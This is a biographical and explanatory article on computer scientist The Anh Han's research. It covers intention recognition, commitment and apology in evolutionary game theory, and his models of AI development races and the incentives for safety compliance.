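# The Anh Han: a career from intention recognition to models of the AI race

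## Who is The Anh Han, and what path led him to Teesside?

The Anh Han is a Vietnamese-born Professor of Computer Science at Teesside University in Middlesbrough, in north-east England, where he leads the Center for Digital Innovation. He has long studied why self-interested individuals make sacrifices to help one another, and what makes them stop. He uses evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies spread in a population when its members copy the successful ones more often. Teesside University credits him with one book and more than 100 refereed papers, many of them unrelated to AI risk. Since 2018, much of his work has been about AI safety, particularly what happens when developers race one another to build a powerful system.

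Anyone who studies cooperation would recognise the problem in such a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Han as a corresponding author, describes how each company can develop slowly and safely, or move faster and risk losing all of its final reward. Safety work slows a company down, which hurts most when its rivals do not keep to the same standard. So even a company that would willingly be careful if its rivals were too has a reason to cut corners.

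The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI safety, paid for Han's first project on AI races. In the institute's profile *The Anh Han*, he explains his motive by writing that AI technologies "can pose significant global risks to our civilization" unless people develop them safely and regulate them properly. He also worries about regulation that the level of risk does not justify.

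### From St Petersburg to Middlesbrough

Han won several prizes at mathematical olympiads as a schoolboy, and in 2003 he went to the applied mathematics faculty of St Petersburg State University on a Vietnamese national scholarship. He graduated in 2007 with a bachelor's degree in computer science. His first two papers, which appear in his list *Publications*, are about preprocessing for handwriting recognition, which means cleaning up written input before software reads it. He presented one at a St Petersburg conference in April 2007. He wrote the other in Russian with his supervisor, Igor Bratchikov, and it appeared in the university's journal in September 2008, after he had left Russia and stopped working on handwriting recognition.

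From 2007 to 2009, Han took a master's in computational logic on an Erasmus Mundus scholarship, a European Union award for degrees taken in more than one country. He earned a double degree from the Technical University of Dresden and the New University of Lisbon, dated 23 June 2009 in his CV. His supervisor was Luís Moniz Pereira, a Lisbon computer scientist who also supervised his doctorate and has written papers with him ever since.

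A four-year Portuguese national grant supported Han's doctorate from January 2010. He finished in less than two and a half years, receiving his PhD in Lisbon on 11 May 2012 for a thesis on recognising intentions and making commitments. The jury, listed at the front of Han (2012), *Intention Recognition, Commitment and Their Roles in the Evolution of Cooperation*, included Pereira; Francisco Santos, who had guided the evolutionary half of the research; and Tom Lenaerts, who had come as an examiner. Eight years later, all three co-authored Han's main paper about the AI race.

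Lenaerts was also his next host. From October 2012 to September 2014, Han was a postdoctoral fellow, funded by the Belgian research foundation FWO, at the AI Lab of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the city's Dutch-speaking university. During the same period he was a visiting researcher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, its French-speaking counterpart.

Teesside hired him as a lecturer in October 2014 and later promoted him to senior lecturer. He became a reader (roughly an American associate professor) in August 2019 and a professor in May 2021. Biographies that give him a lower rank are out of date. In spring 2026 the university's profile listed him as professor and head of the Center for Digital Innovation, and Pham and colleagues still listed him there that August.

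### Programs that look ahead

Han trained in logic programming as a master's student, and the doctorate builds directly on that training. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules and a general-purpose engine works out what follows from them, whereas in ordinary programming the programmer writes the steps the computer should carry out.

His first project in the field concerned P-log, a language that extends answer set programming. In this branch of logic programming, one set of rules can have several consistent sets of conclusions, each describing a way the world might be. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) describes how P-log adds probabilities, which measure how strongly an agent believes something. The logical part of a P-log program defines the possibilities, and the probabilistic part assigns them probabilities.

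A prototype already existed. In *An implementation of extended P-log using XASP* (2008), Han, Carroline and Damásio built another on top of XSB, a logic programming system that stores the answers to sub-questions so that it doesn't have to solve them twice. Their version was usually faster than the existing one and could handle kinds of query that the other couldn't. The work implemented a theory that other people had developed, but it earned Han a place on the programme of an international conference one year into his master's.

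Han's work with Pereira was more ambitious. In *Evolution Prospection in Decision Making* (2009), Pereira and Han tried to write programs that choose by looking ahead at their own possible futures. "Evolution" here means the course an agent's decisions take over time, not biological evolution.

Each cycle of such a program starts with observations, which activate goals. The program then searches for combinations of available actions that would meet all the active goals without breaking any constraint. Some preferences narrow the options before the program works out their consequences, and others compare the consequences of the options that remain. The agent commits to the preferred option, and the program adds that commitment to the knowledge it uses in the next cycle.

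Commitments differ in how long they bind. A hard commitment can never be undone, an ongoing one holds until the agent reverses it, and a temporary one lapses after a single step. Pereira and Han illustrate this with John, who is buying an air ticket. If he has money, he buys the flexible ticket, which is an ongoing commitment, and when his mother falls ill he cancels it and stays at home. If he has just spent his money on a car, he can afford only the saver ticket, which is a hard commitment because he can't return it. When his mother falls ill, he stays at home and loses the fare.

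A second example shows the benefit of looking further ahead. A general can save only one of two cities from attack. City A has 1,000 inhabitants and city B has 2,000, so a general who looks one step ahead saves B. But a man in city A knows a secret about the enemy, and a counter-attack on the enemy's big city the next day can be expected to succeed only if the man is alive. Taking the big city gives a 0.9 chance of winning the war, and taking the enemy's small city gives 0.01. A program that looks two steps ahead compares three futures (save A and attack the big city, save A and attack the small one, save B and attack the small one) and picks the first.

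Pereira and Han wrote the 0.9 and the 0.01 into the code by hand, along with the rule that a higher chance of victory is better. The program does only the search and the bookkeeping, and the enemy in it never reacts.

Han went on to fill that last gap. His master's thesis already combined evolution prospection with intention recognition, the ability to infer what another agent is trying to do from its observed actions and their context. In *Intention-based Decision Making with Evolution Prospection* (2011), a later paper from his doctoral years, Han and Pereira called this ability "an important aspect not explored so far" in their system and added it. The notion of commitment also changed. In the ticket example John binds only himself, whereas in the thesis one player proposes a commitment to another.

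### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Once there are two agents, each with its own interests, the natural tool is game theory, and the game at the centre of Han's work on cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Any payoffs with the right ordering will do, and these are the usual textbook ones, with the row player's payoff first:

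| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

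Classical game theory assumes that players reason like this, but evolutionary game theory does not. Han's short introduction to the field, *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), traces it to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price worked out a mathematical account of contests between animals. Animals inherit their behaviour, and those whose behaviour brings higher payoffs leave more offspring, so payoff represents biological fitness. Among people or companies, imitation replaces inheritance, as those who are doing badly copy those who are doing well.

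Defectors still earn more than cooperators. Suppose a fraction x of a very large population cooperates and everyone meets everyone else at random. A cooperator earns 3 from each cooperator it meets and nothing from defectors, so it averages 3x. A defector earns 5 from each cooperator and 1 from each other defector, so it averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The defector's average is higher by 1 + x, which is positive for any x. If half the population cooperates, for instance, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3.

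The standard equation for such large populations, the replicator equation, makes the share of a strategy grow in proportion to its lead over the average. Here it gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x),

which is negative for every mixed population. Cooperation shrinks until it is gone. Meanwhile the average payoff across everybody, which Han's models call social welfare, is 1 + 3x − x². It slides from 3 when all cooperate to 1 when none do. Every individual who switches is copying someone better off, and the population gets steadily poorer.

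### What a finite population adds

Real populations are finite, and chance matters in small ones. A strategy that does worse on average can still spread for a while because a few players happen to copy it. Much of Han's work therefore uses methods for finite populations, often of about 100 players.

A common version goes as follows. At each step one player compares its average payoff with that of another, chosen at random, and copies the other with probability

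1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the other's payoff minus its own. The number β, the intensity of selection, sets how much success counts. At β = 0 the player tosses a coin. At a high β it almost always copies whoever is doing better and almost never anyone doing worse. Very occasionally a player also tries a strategy at random, which keeps a lost strategy from being lost for good.

If such experiments are rare enough, everyone in the population nearly always uses the same strategy. Occasionally one player switches to a different strategy, which either dies out or takes over before the next experiment. We therefore need to calculate the chance of a takeover. With the payoffs above, 100 players and β = 0.1, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators about 18% of the time, while a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors about once in 22 million tries. If payoffs made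 no difference, either would take over 1% of the time.

Together, these chances define a Markov chain in which the population moves from one uniform state to another. The share of time it spends in each state over the long run, called the stationary distribution, is the main output of these models. In the example, the population spends about four million times as long in defection as in cooperation. With β at zero it would divide its time equally, so the result depends on how strongly players respond to success as well as on the game.

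Han uses the same procedure for AI, with 100 development teams in place of the abstract players. There are three strategies (always safe, always unsafe, and safe only so long as the others have been), so the chain has three states. The output is how often unsafe development prevails at a given level of risk and speed. This frequency describes an imaginary population under payoffs that the modeller has chosen, so it doesn't forecast what share of real companies will skip their safety tests. It is useful for comparison, because the modeller can change the risk or add a penalty and see which way the frequency moves and what happens to social welfare.

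When there are only two or three strategies and every player meets every other, a computer can calculate the stationary distribution directly from formulas. Exact results are hard to get when players are on a complicated network and meet only their neighbours, so researchers simulate the copying process many times and average the results.

Under either method, plain cooperators have little chance of doing well in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet people and animals do cooperate, and in 2005 the journal *Science* listed the evolution of cooperative behaviour among the 125 biggest questions facing science. Explaining it requires adding something to the game, and in his Lisbon thesis Han added players who try to read one another's intentions and players who ask for a commitment before they start.

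## What did his work in Lisbon and Brussels show about intentions and commitments?

A player who could tell whether another player intended to cooperate would know when cooperating was safe. Han needed a method for inferring intentions before he could model such players in an evolving population, and he developed one with Pereira in the first half of his thesis. In the second half, he studied how this ability affects cooperation and what players can do when they have no evidence of each other's intentions.

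### A network that grows with each action

Han built the method from Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that lists its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. Given the values of some variables, a program can calculate how likely the others are. Han's networks have three layers. Reasons, such as being thirsty, point to intentions, such as finding a drink, and intentions point to actions, such as looking around the room.

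A network containing every possible reason, intention and action would be too big to compute with, so the program assembles only the part it needs from a store of small fragments. When it observes an action, it fetches the fragments that link this action to possible intentions, joins them and adds the reasons behind each intention. It then calculates how likely each intention is, drops any that are much less likely than the top one, and repeats this for the next action.

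The joining rule treats each intention as a separate possible cause. If intention i would produce the action with probability qᵢ on its own, several intentions together produce it with probability

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

Han's running example is an elderly man alone in his flat. An assistance system detects that the man is looking for something in the living room. He may want a book, a drink, the TV remote or the light switch. Han sets the probability that the man looks around at 0.9 if he wants a book and 0.7 if he wants a drink, so if he wants both it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.97. The system also detects that the light is on and the television is off. Given these observations, the probability that he wants the book is 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the remote, 0.49 for the drink and 0.01 for the switch. These add up to more than 1 because he may want several things at once.

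Then he opens the fridge. The program removes the light switch from the possibilities, adds food and recalculates: food 0.63, book 0.57, drink 0.55, remote 0.47. Background facts can change the answer again. If it is six o'clock and he ate half an hour ago but last drank at two, a drink leads with 0.77 and food falls to 0.21.

Han made up those probabilities for illustration. To test the program on real behaviour, he used the Linux plan corpus, which records 56 people in the University of Rochester's computer science department typing commands to reach assigned goals, such as finding a file with a certain name. The corpus has 547 sessions, 19 goals and 43 kinds of command. Han trained the program on all the sessions but one, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each session. The program made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, and each prediction could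 be one goal or a shortlist of up to four.

| Goals named | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 78.6% | 30.8% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 84.7% | 46.9% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 87.0% | 51.8% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 88.3% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

Precision is the share of the program's predictions that were right. Recall is the share of all its chances to predict that produced a right answer, and convergence measures how early it settled on the right goal. When it could name only one goal, nearly four in five of its predictions were right, but it often made no prediction. Han reports 14% better precision here than the best earlier result, which Armentano and Amandi published in 2009. Like earlier researchers, he chose the thresholds that scored best on this same data, which probably inflates the figures a little.

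The corpus couldn't test the method's most distinctive feature, its use of reasons and context. It records no reasons, and each user pursued a single goal to the end. Without them, the calculation reduces to multiplying each goal's prior probability by the probabilities of the commands seen so far. Han therefore generated artificial data in which players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma sometimes switched strategy midway by copying someone more successful. Precision rose by about 5% when the program had data on whether a player had met someone they might copy and how well each was doing. It rose by about 15% when the program also had data on the other player's strategy. These gains come from simulated players who change their minds according to the same formula that the program uses, so real people's intentions would probably be harder to recognize.

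### Intention recognisers against tit-for-tat

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play many rounds, and their past moves are evidence of what they intend. The classic strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It handles mistakes poorly, because if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they can keep retaliating against each other for many rounds. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates even after the other player defects. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move did well and switches otherwise. This corrects mistakes, but players who always defect can exploit it.

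Han gave his first intention recognisers a small Bayesian network in which the other player's trust shapes its intention, and its intention shapes its moves. The calculation boils down to a simple rule. Over the last M rounds, let Q be the number of times the other player cooperated minus the number of times it defected, and let P be the same count for the recogniser's own moves. The recogniser cooperates if

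sP + Q ≥ 0,

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how much it expects its own good conduct to earn cooperation. With s = 0.2, a recogniser that has cooperated in all of the last ten rounds goes on cooperating even if the other player has defected in six of them. At seven it stops.

Han put recognisers that remember only two rounds into populations of 100, along with players who always cooperate and players who always defect. He then ran the same calculation with tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift in place of the recognisers. Pairs played ten rounds on average. The table gives the share of time that everyone in the population used the named strategy. The benefit-to-cost ratio is the benefit of cooperation to the other player divided by its cost to the cooperator.

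| Setting | Intention recognition | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% errors, weaker selection, benefit-to-cost ratio 2 | 68% | 54% | 4% |
| 10% errors, stronger selection, benefit-to-cost ratio 3 | 91% | 10% | 0% |

Win-stay-lose-shift does better when tit-for-tat players are present to limit the number of defectors. But with all five strategies present, intention recognisers still dominated the population most of the time.

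Han, Pereira and Santos presented a second kind of recogniser in *The Role of Intention Recognition in the Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*, before the thesis was finished. It learns from a collection of past games to identify which strategy it is facing, then plays whatever earned most against that strategy. The version in the thesis identified the right strategy 82% of the time, but only 58% of the time when facing win-stay-lose-shift.

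In games without errors, this recogniser cooperates with an unconditional cooperator for two rounds, then defects from the third round on because that player never retaliates. Against tit-for-tat, it defects in rounds three and four, meets retaliation, and cooperates from the fifth. It therefore ends up exploiting only players who don't retaliate, which removes the unconditional cooperators that defectors also exploit.

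In one set of simulations, Han started with 80 defectors and 40 players of each other kind: unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat, its generous version, win-stay-lose-shift and recognisers. Cooperation produced twice what the cooperator gave up, and 3% of moves were errors. The recognisers always won, and the defectors won when Han left the recognisers out. However, win-stay-lose-shift beat the recognisers when errors reached 5% and players responded strongly to success. Han also reports that deducting points from the recognisers for their mental effort made little difference as long as the deduction was small compared with what a player gave up by cooperating.

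Besides guiding the research, Santos helped Han meet other researchers. He and Jorge Pacheco, whose computer cluster ran several of the simulations, helped arrange a visit to Arne Traulsen's group at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. Traulsen had helped establish the copying rule for finite populations that Han has used ever since.

### The commitment game

Two strangers who meet only once have no past moves from which to infer each other's intentions. For this case, Han turned to prior commitment, in which one player proposes an agreement before the game and whoever breaks it must compensate the other.

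The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, from highest to lowest, are T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. A proposer pays a cost e to arrange an agreement and asks the other player to commit to cooperating. If the other player refuses, the two don't play and the proposer loses e. If the other player accepts and cooperates, the proposer gets R − e and the other player gets R. If the other player accepts and then defects, they pay the proposer compensation d, so the proposer gets S + d − e and the defector gets T − d.

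Han pitted proposers against three other strategies. Plain cooperators accept agreements but never propose them, plain defectors refuse them, and fake committers accept them and then defect. His main numerical case uses T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, with a cost of 0.05 for arranging an agreement and compensation of 4.

| A proposer meets | Proposer gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| another proposer (one of them pays) | 0.975 on average | 0.975 on average |
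| a plain cooperator | 0.95 | 1 |
| a plain defector | −0.05 | 0 |
| a fake committer | 2.95 | −2 |

In a population of 100, proposers prevail 77% of the time, plain defectors 19%, and the other two strategies 2% each. Defection persists because plain cooperators leave arranging commitments to others and so earn slightly more than proposers. Plain cooperators can therefore replace the proposers, after which they have no protection against defectors.

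Commitment spreads when agreements are cheap to arrange and expensive to break. In a large population, a single newcomer has a better than random chance of taking over if its payoff against its own kind, plus twice its payoff against the residents, exceeds what a resident gets against the newcomer's kind plus twice what residents get from each other. For a proposer among plain defectors, this means (R − e/2) − 2e > 0, or

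e < 2R/5.

For a proposer among fake committers it means

d > (T − R − 2S)/3 + 5e/6.

Han also requires that proposers replace fake committers more readily than fake committers replace proposers, which gives d > (T − R − S)/2 + 3e/4. With the payoffs above, e must be under 0.4 and d over about 1.04, and the numerical case meets both conditions comfortably.

The result depends heavily on d, and Han assumes that somebody can collect it. He suggests that it could be a deposit, a penalty in a contract, a damaged reputation or even a bad conscience, but the thesis doesn't cover how to set it up. So the model shows how strong an agreement must be without explaining what would make it that strong, which matters a good deal for safety commitments by AI developers. Han also noticed that a proposer earns three times as much from a defaulter as from an honest partner, so some players might lure others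 into harsh agreements and then stop them from keeping their word.

Springer published a book based on the thesis in 2013.

### Free-riders and apologies

By then Han was in Brussels, where a €180,000 FWO fellowship paid for his project "Adaptive Preferences for a Changing World", about how preferences and groups evolve together. Lenaerts joined Pereira and Santos as a regular co-author.

The four of them returned to the commitment game in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) and compared it with costly punishment, in which players pay to punish defectors without any prior agreement. They also added commitment free-riders, who cooperate if someone else pays to arrange an agreement and defect otherwise. Setting high compensation for breaking an agreement doesn't work against free-riders because they never break one.

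Free-riders do badly with each other, which holds them back. With the payoffs above, a free-rider gets 1 from a proposer, who gets 0.95, but two free-riders get nothing. Proposers therefore keep the advantage while e, the amount deducted for making an agreement, is small. The thesis tests which strategy replaces the other more readily, and by that test free-riders gain the advantage once e exceeds two-thirds of R. When e is 0.8, for example, proposers average 0.6 with each other and only 0.2 with free-riders, who still get 1.

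*Emergence of Cooperation via Intention Recognition, Commitment, and Apology*, a summary of the research by Han, Pereira and colleagues, reports that commitment produces substantial cooperation when the arrangement cost is low enough relative to the benefit, especially if proposers insist on sharing that cost. Commitment also produces more cooperation than costly punishment does. The thesis had already suggested that this is because a punisher gives up some of its own payoff to hurt the defector and gets nothing back, whereas a proposer receives compensation on terms both sides accepted.

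These games last one round, and nobody makes mistakes. In longer relationships people sometimes defect by accident, which looks just like defecting on purpose. In their 2013 work on apology, the same four researchers let players who defect by mistake compensate the other side before the next round. With the payoffs above, a mistaken defection leaves the offender with 2 and the victim with −1. An apology worth 2 would raise the victim's payoff to 1, the same as if both had cooperated, and reduce the offender's to 0.

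A population made up entirely of apologisers can cooperate perfectly, but fake apologisers can exploit it by accepting payments for other people's mistakes and never paying for their own. Han and colleagues found that apology alone did not produce high levels of cooperation. It worked much better between players who had first made a commitment. These players tended to use much more costly apologies, which fake apologisers are less able to exploit. With or without a commitment, an apology had to be costly enough to count as sincere.

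Luis Martinez-Vaquero, a researcher in Lenaerts's Brussels groups, led the follow-up with Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015). They studied agreements that cover a series of rounds. When an agreement failed and apology was not an option, the most successful players took revenge by defecting in the remaining rounds. Once the model included costly apology and forgiveness, agreements could survive even frequent mistakes, provided the apology passed a threshold of sincerity. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, a paper by other researchers on the evolution of guilt, cites Han's work among the models in which apologies succeed because they are costly. Han also received £5,000 from Teesside for a 2015–2017 project on why people find it so hard to say sorry.

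### Proposing only when in doubt

Free-riders thrive when agreements are expensive, so it makes sense to arrange fewer of them. People don't usually draw up contracts with close friends, whose behaviour they can predict. The final chapter of results in the thesis, which Han, Pereira and Santos also published as the paper *Intention Recognition, Commitment and the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses this idea to combine intention recognition with commitment. A player first predicts what the other will do. If its confidence is above a threshold, it acts on the prediction, and if not, it proposes an agreement.

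In that first version, the player's confidence in each meeting is a random number between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its prediction is right. With a threshold of 0.6, the player relies on its prediction in 40% of meetings and is right in 80% of those. With the payoffs above but an agreement cost of 0.75, a player who always proposes an agreement loses 0.75 on meeting a plain defector. The conditional proposer loses 0.75 in the 60% of meetings where it proposes and 1 in the 8% where it wrongly trusts the defector, for an average loss of 0.53. If an agreement costs only 0.05, the conditional proposer loses 0.11 on average and the player who always proposes loses 0.05, so prediction helps against defectors only when agreements are expensive.

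The first version left out commitment free-riders. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) tested conditional proposers against these free-riders and against constant proposers, fake committers, plain cooperators and plain defectors. They also varied the accuracy of predictions separately from the player's confidence.

Conditional proposers prevailed over a wide range of thresholds, and an intermediate one usually worked best. If the threshold was too low, they trusted poor predictions and free-riders took over. If it was too high, they arranged agreements they didn't need. At an arrangement cost of 2, free-riders displaced the constant proposers but not the conditional ones. The gain in cooperation was largest when agreements were weak, meaning that the arrangement cost was high or the compensation was low. At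 even higher arrangement costs, or when predictions were too inaccurate, free-riders won.

Two assumptions help the conditional proposers. When one of them meets a constant proposer, Han and colleagues have the constant proposer pay for the agreement every time, on the grounds that the other is still predicting, so the conditional proposer gets some agreements for free. In the 2012 version, a player who mistakes a cooperator for a defector defects and collects T, so some of its wrong predictions raise its payoff.

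## How did he turn to the AI race, and what did his model find?

By 2018, companies and governments were spending heavily on AI and describing it as a contest. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had spent years working out when self-interested players keep their agreements. According to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, they worried about where this contest would lead, especially its unforeseen consequences, and decided to apply to the Future of Life Institute together.

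*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced on 25 July that the Future of Life Institute had chosen ten projects to fund with money from Elon Musk. Han's was to receive $224,747. According to the abstract in the institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), the project would model how developers behave in a race and which incentives would make them keep to safety agreements, "without undue restrictions that would slow down development". Han said the project was also a chance to "validate our prior results on the importance of commitments".

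Teesside University, which led the project, dates it from 30 November 2018 to 31 July 2021. The Lisbon partner gives the dates as 1 September 2018 to 31 August 2020 in NOVA LINCS's *Incentives for safety agreement compliance in AI Race* (2021).

### From commitments to safety rules

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts presented their research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, at a conference on AI ethics in 2019. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already published a game-theoretic model in which teams racing to build the first powerful AI skimp on safety. But the teams in that model didn't change their strategies over time, and the model didn't cover incentives. Han and his colleagues proposed to add both.

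Han and colleagues started from his commitment game and replaced the choice between cooperating and defecting with a choice between following and ignoring safety precautions. They also planned to drop the old game's assumption that whoever breaks an agreement always pays compensation. Instead, a team would have to decide after each round whether to punish a rival that had broken an agreement, perhaps by refusing to share knowledge with it or by damaging its reputation so that it struggled to recruit. An outside institution could also punish the rival, for example by excluding it from a common pool of AI tools.

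The agenda included initial calculations for two teams. When the prize was large, teams that ignored safety won across a wide range of risks, even against teams that reciprocated. Han and colleagues concluded that useful measures would have to change how fast teams could develop AI.

### The rules of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) analysed the model in full in *To regulate or not*. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020, with a new subtitle that describes the race as "idealised". In the published abstract, they note that believing in a race can have real consequences whether or not there is one.

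Two developers each need W rounds of work to achieve supremacy in some field of AI. In every round, each either follows safety precautions or ignores them. A safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Each round, the two divide a benefit b, the income from intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes the prize B, and they split it if they finish together.

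In each round, others may find out that a developer is being unsafe, in which case it earns nothing for that round. An unsafe developer may also cause a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p for a developer that is never safe, half of p for one that is safe half the time, and zero for one that is always safe.

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. With these values, a race of 100 rounds, a disaster risk of 0.6 and no detection, the average payoffs per round are as follows, with the row player's first:

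| | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 61 |
| **Unsafe** | 61, 0.6 | 31, 31 |

Two safe developers each get 5,000 from the prize, or 50 per round, plus 1 per round from their products after safety costs. Two unsafe developers also get 5,000 each, but in two-thirds of the time. With product income, that would be 77 per round, but a 60% chance of losing it all lowers the average to 31. The payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

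### Two thresholds and three zones

In a short race, the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. Leaving them out, a developer gets B/(2W) per round if everyone is safe and (1 − p)sB/(2W) if everyone is unsafe. Safety is therefore better for developers as a whole when 1 > (1 − p)s, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads by imitation is a separate matter. In a large population, safe newcomers replace unsafe developers more readily than the reverse if a safe developer's payoffs against the two types add up to more than an unsafe developer's. A safe developer gets B/(2W) against its own kind and practically nothing against an unsafe one, which always finishes first. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p)sB/(2W) against its own kind and twice that against a safe one. Safety therefore wins when 1 > 3(1 − p)s, or

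p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they create three zones:

| Disaster risk | Better for developers as a whole | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

At a risk of 0.6, developers race unsafely and get an average payoff of 31. If a regulator made them all follow the precautions, each would get 51. At a risk of 0.1, unsafe developers average 69, so the same rule would lower each one's payoff by 18. Han and his co-authors call this over-regulation, and their later papers are mainly about how to avoid it.

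The case for unsafe development at low risk depends entirely on the model counting payoff per round. Two unsafe developers win no more than two safe ones, but they win sooner, and a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time is worth 1.5 times as much per round. If the model counted payoff per race, all-safe development would be better at any risk above 1%. So the innovation zone makes sense where a developer can move straight on to another equally valuable race, or where society gains a lot from having the technology early.

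Han and colleagues also included conditionally safe developers, who play tit-for-tat with safety in place of cooperation. Tit-for-tat can do well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because losing one round matters little. In a short race, however, losing the first round means losing the prize, because the unsafe rival gets ahead, both then move at the same speed, and the conditional developer never catches up. Adding this strategy does not change either threshold.

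The risk of detection doesn't deter developers in the short race either, because an unsafe developer who gets caught loses only product income. Han and colleagues tried a harsher version in which it also loses this income for many later rounds. The outcome of the short race didn't change, because even a developer caught in every round can still collect the prize. The result shows that small fines don't deter anyone pursuing a huge reward, but it doesn't apply to a regulator who can stop the winner from deploying its system.

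### When the finish is far away

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and product income decides the outcome. Without detection, developers average 1 if all are safe and 2(1 − p) if all are unsafe, where p is the risk, so safety is collectively better for them when p is above 0.5. But conditionally safe developers, for whom losing the first round now matters little, have the advantage over unsafe ones once p is above 0.25.

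In between, developers stay safe even though they would all do better by taking the risk. At a risk of 0.4, their average payoff is 1, but it would be 1.2 if they all took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking here, the opposite of what they recommend for the dilemma zone of a short race. Monitoring also lowers the risk above which safety is better for everyone in a long race, from 0.5 to 0.33 if others catch unsafe developers half the time.

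A regulator would therefore need to know how risky a technology is and roughly how long the race will last. Han and colleagues acknowledge how hard this is by citing the Collingridge dilemma. People can't predict a technology's effects well until they use it widely, and by then it is difficult to change.

Each simulated developer also follows a fixed rule until it copies someone else's, whereas people may react to how the race is going. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which Han wrote with Fernández Domingos, tests this by having pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The maximum disaster risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just done so, and less often when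 they were ahead. These patterns, which come from exploratory analyses, mattered more than participants' attitudes to risk. They suggest that the conditional strategy, which makes little difference in the short-race model, is close to how people behave.

### Slowing rivals down or speeding them up

Speed decides a short race, so the next paper modelled developers who could change one another's speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2021) compared sanctions with rewards. Punishers and rewarders are both always safe. A punisher slows down any rival who was unsafe in the previous round, while a rewarder speeds up safe rivals. Either action also slows the developer who takes it.

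Sanctions reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone, even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. If both are slowed so much that neither can finish, the offender never gets the prize, and safety has the advantage throughout the zone. In ordinary cooperation games, by contrast, punishment works only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher.

Sanctions that slow an unsafe rival a lot and the punisher only a little spread safety even in the innovation zone, where it lowers social welfare. Suppose that punishing slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7 and an unsafe rival from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher then wins the race whatever the risk of disaster.

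Rewards didn't have this side effect, but they were usually weaker. Rewarders are always rare because ordinary safe developers accept their help and give none back. Even so, they sometimes replace unsafe developers and then give way to ordinary safe ones. If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers once the risk reaches 0.44, instead of 0.78. Within the dilemma zone, rewards did better than sanctions only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by much more. Punishers displaced rewarders when both were present.

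Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

### Developers with unequal connections

In the model described so far, every developer could race against and copy every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed developers on networks where they deal only with their neighbours. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2022. Theodor Cimpeanu, the lead author, was a member of Han's group at Teesside.

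The results hardly changed on a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, but they changed a lot on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many connections and most developers have few. In short races, unsafe development became much less common across most of the dilemma zone, especially when a developer's neighbours tended to be connected to each other. In long races, these networks made risk-taking more common, mostly where it was beneficial.

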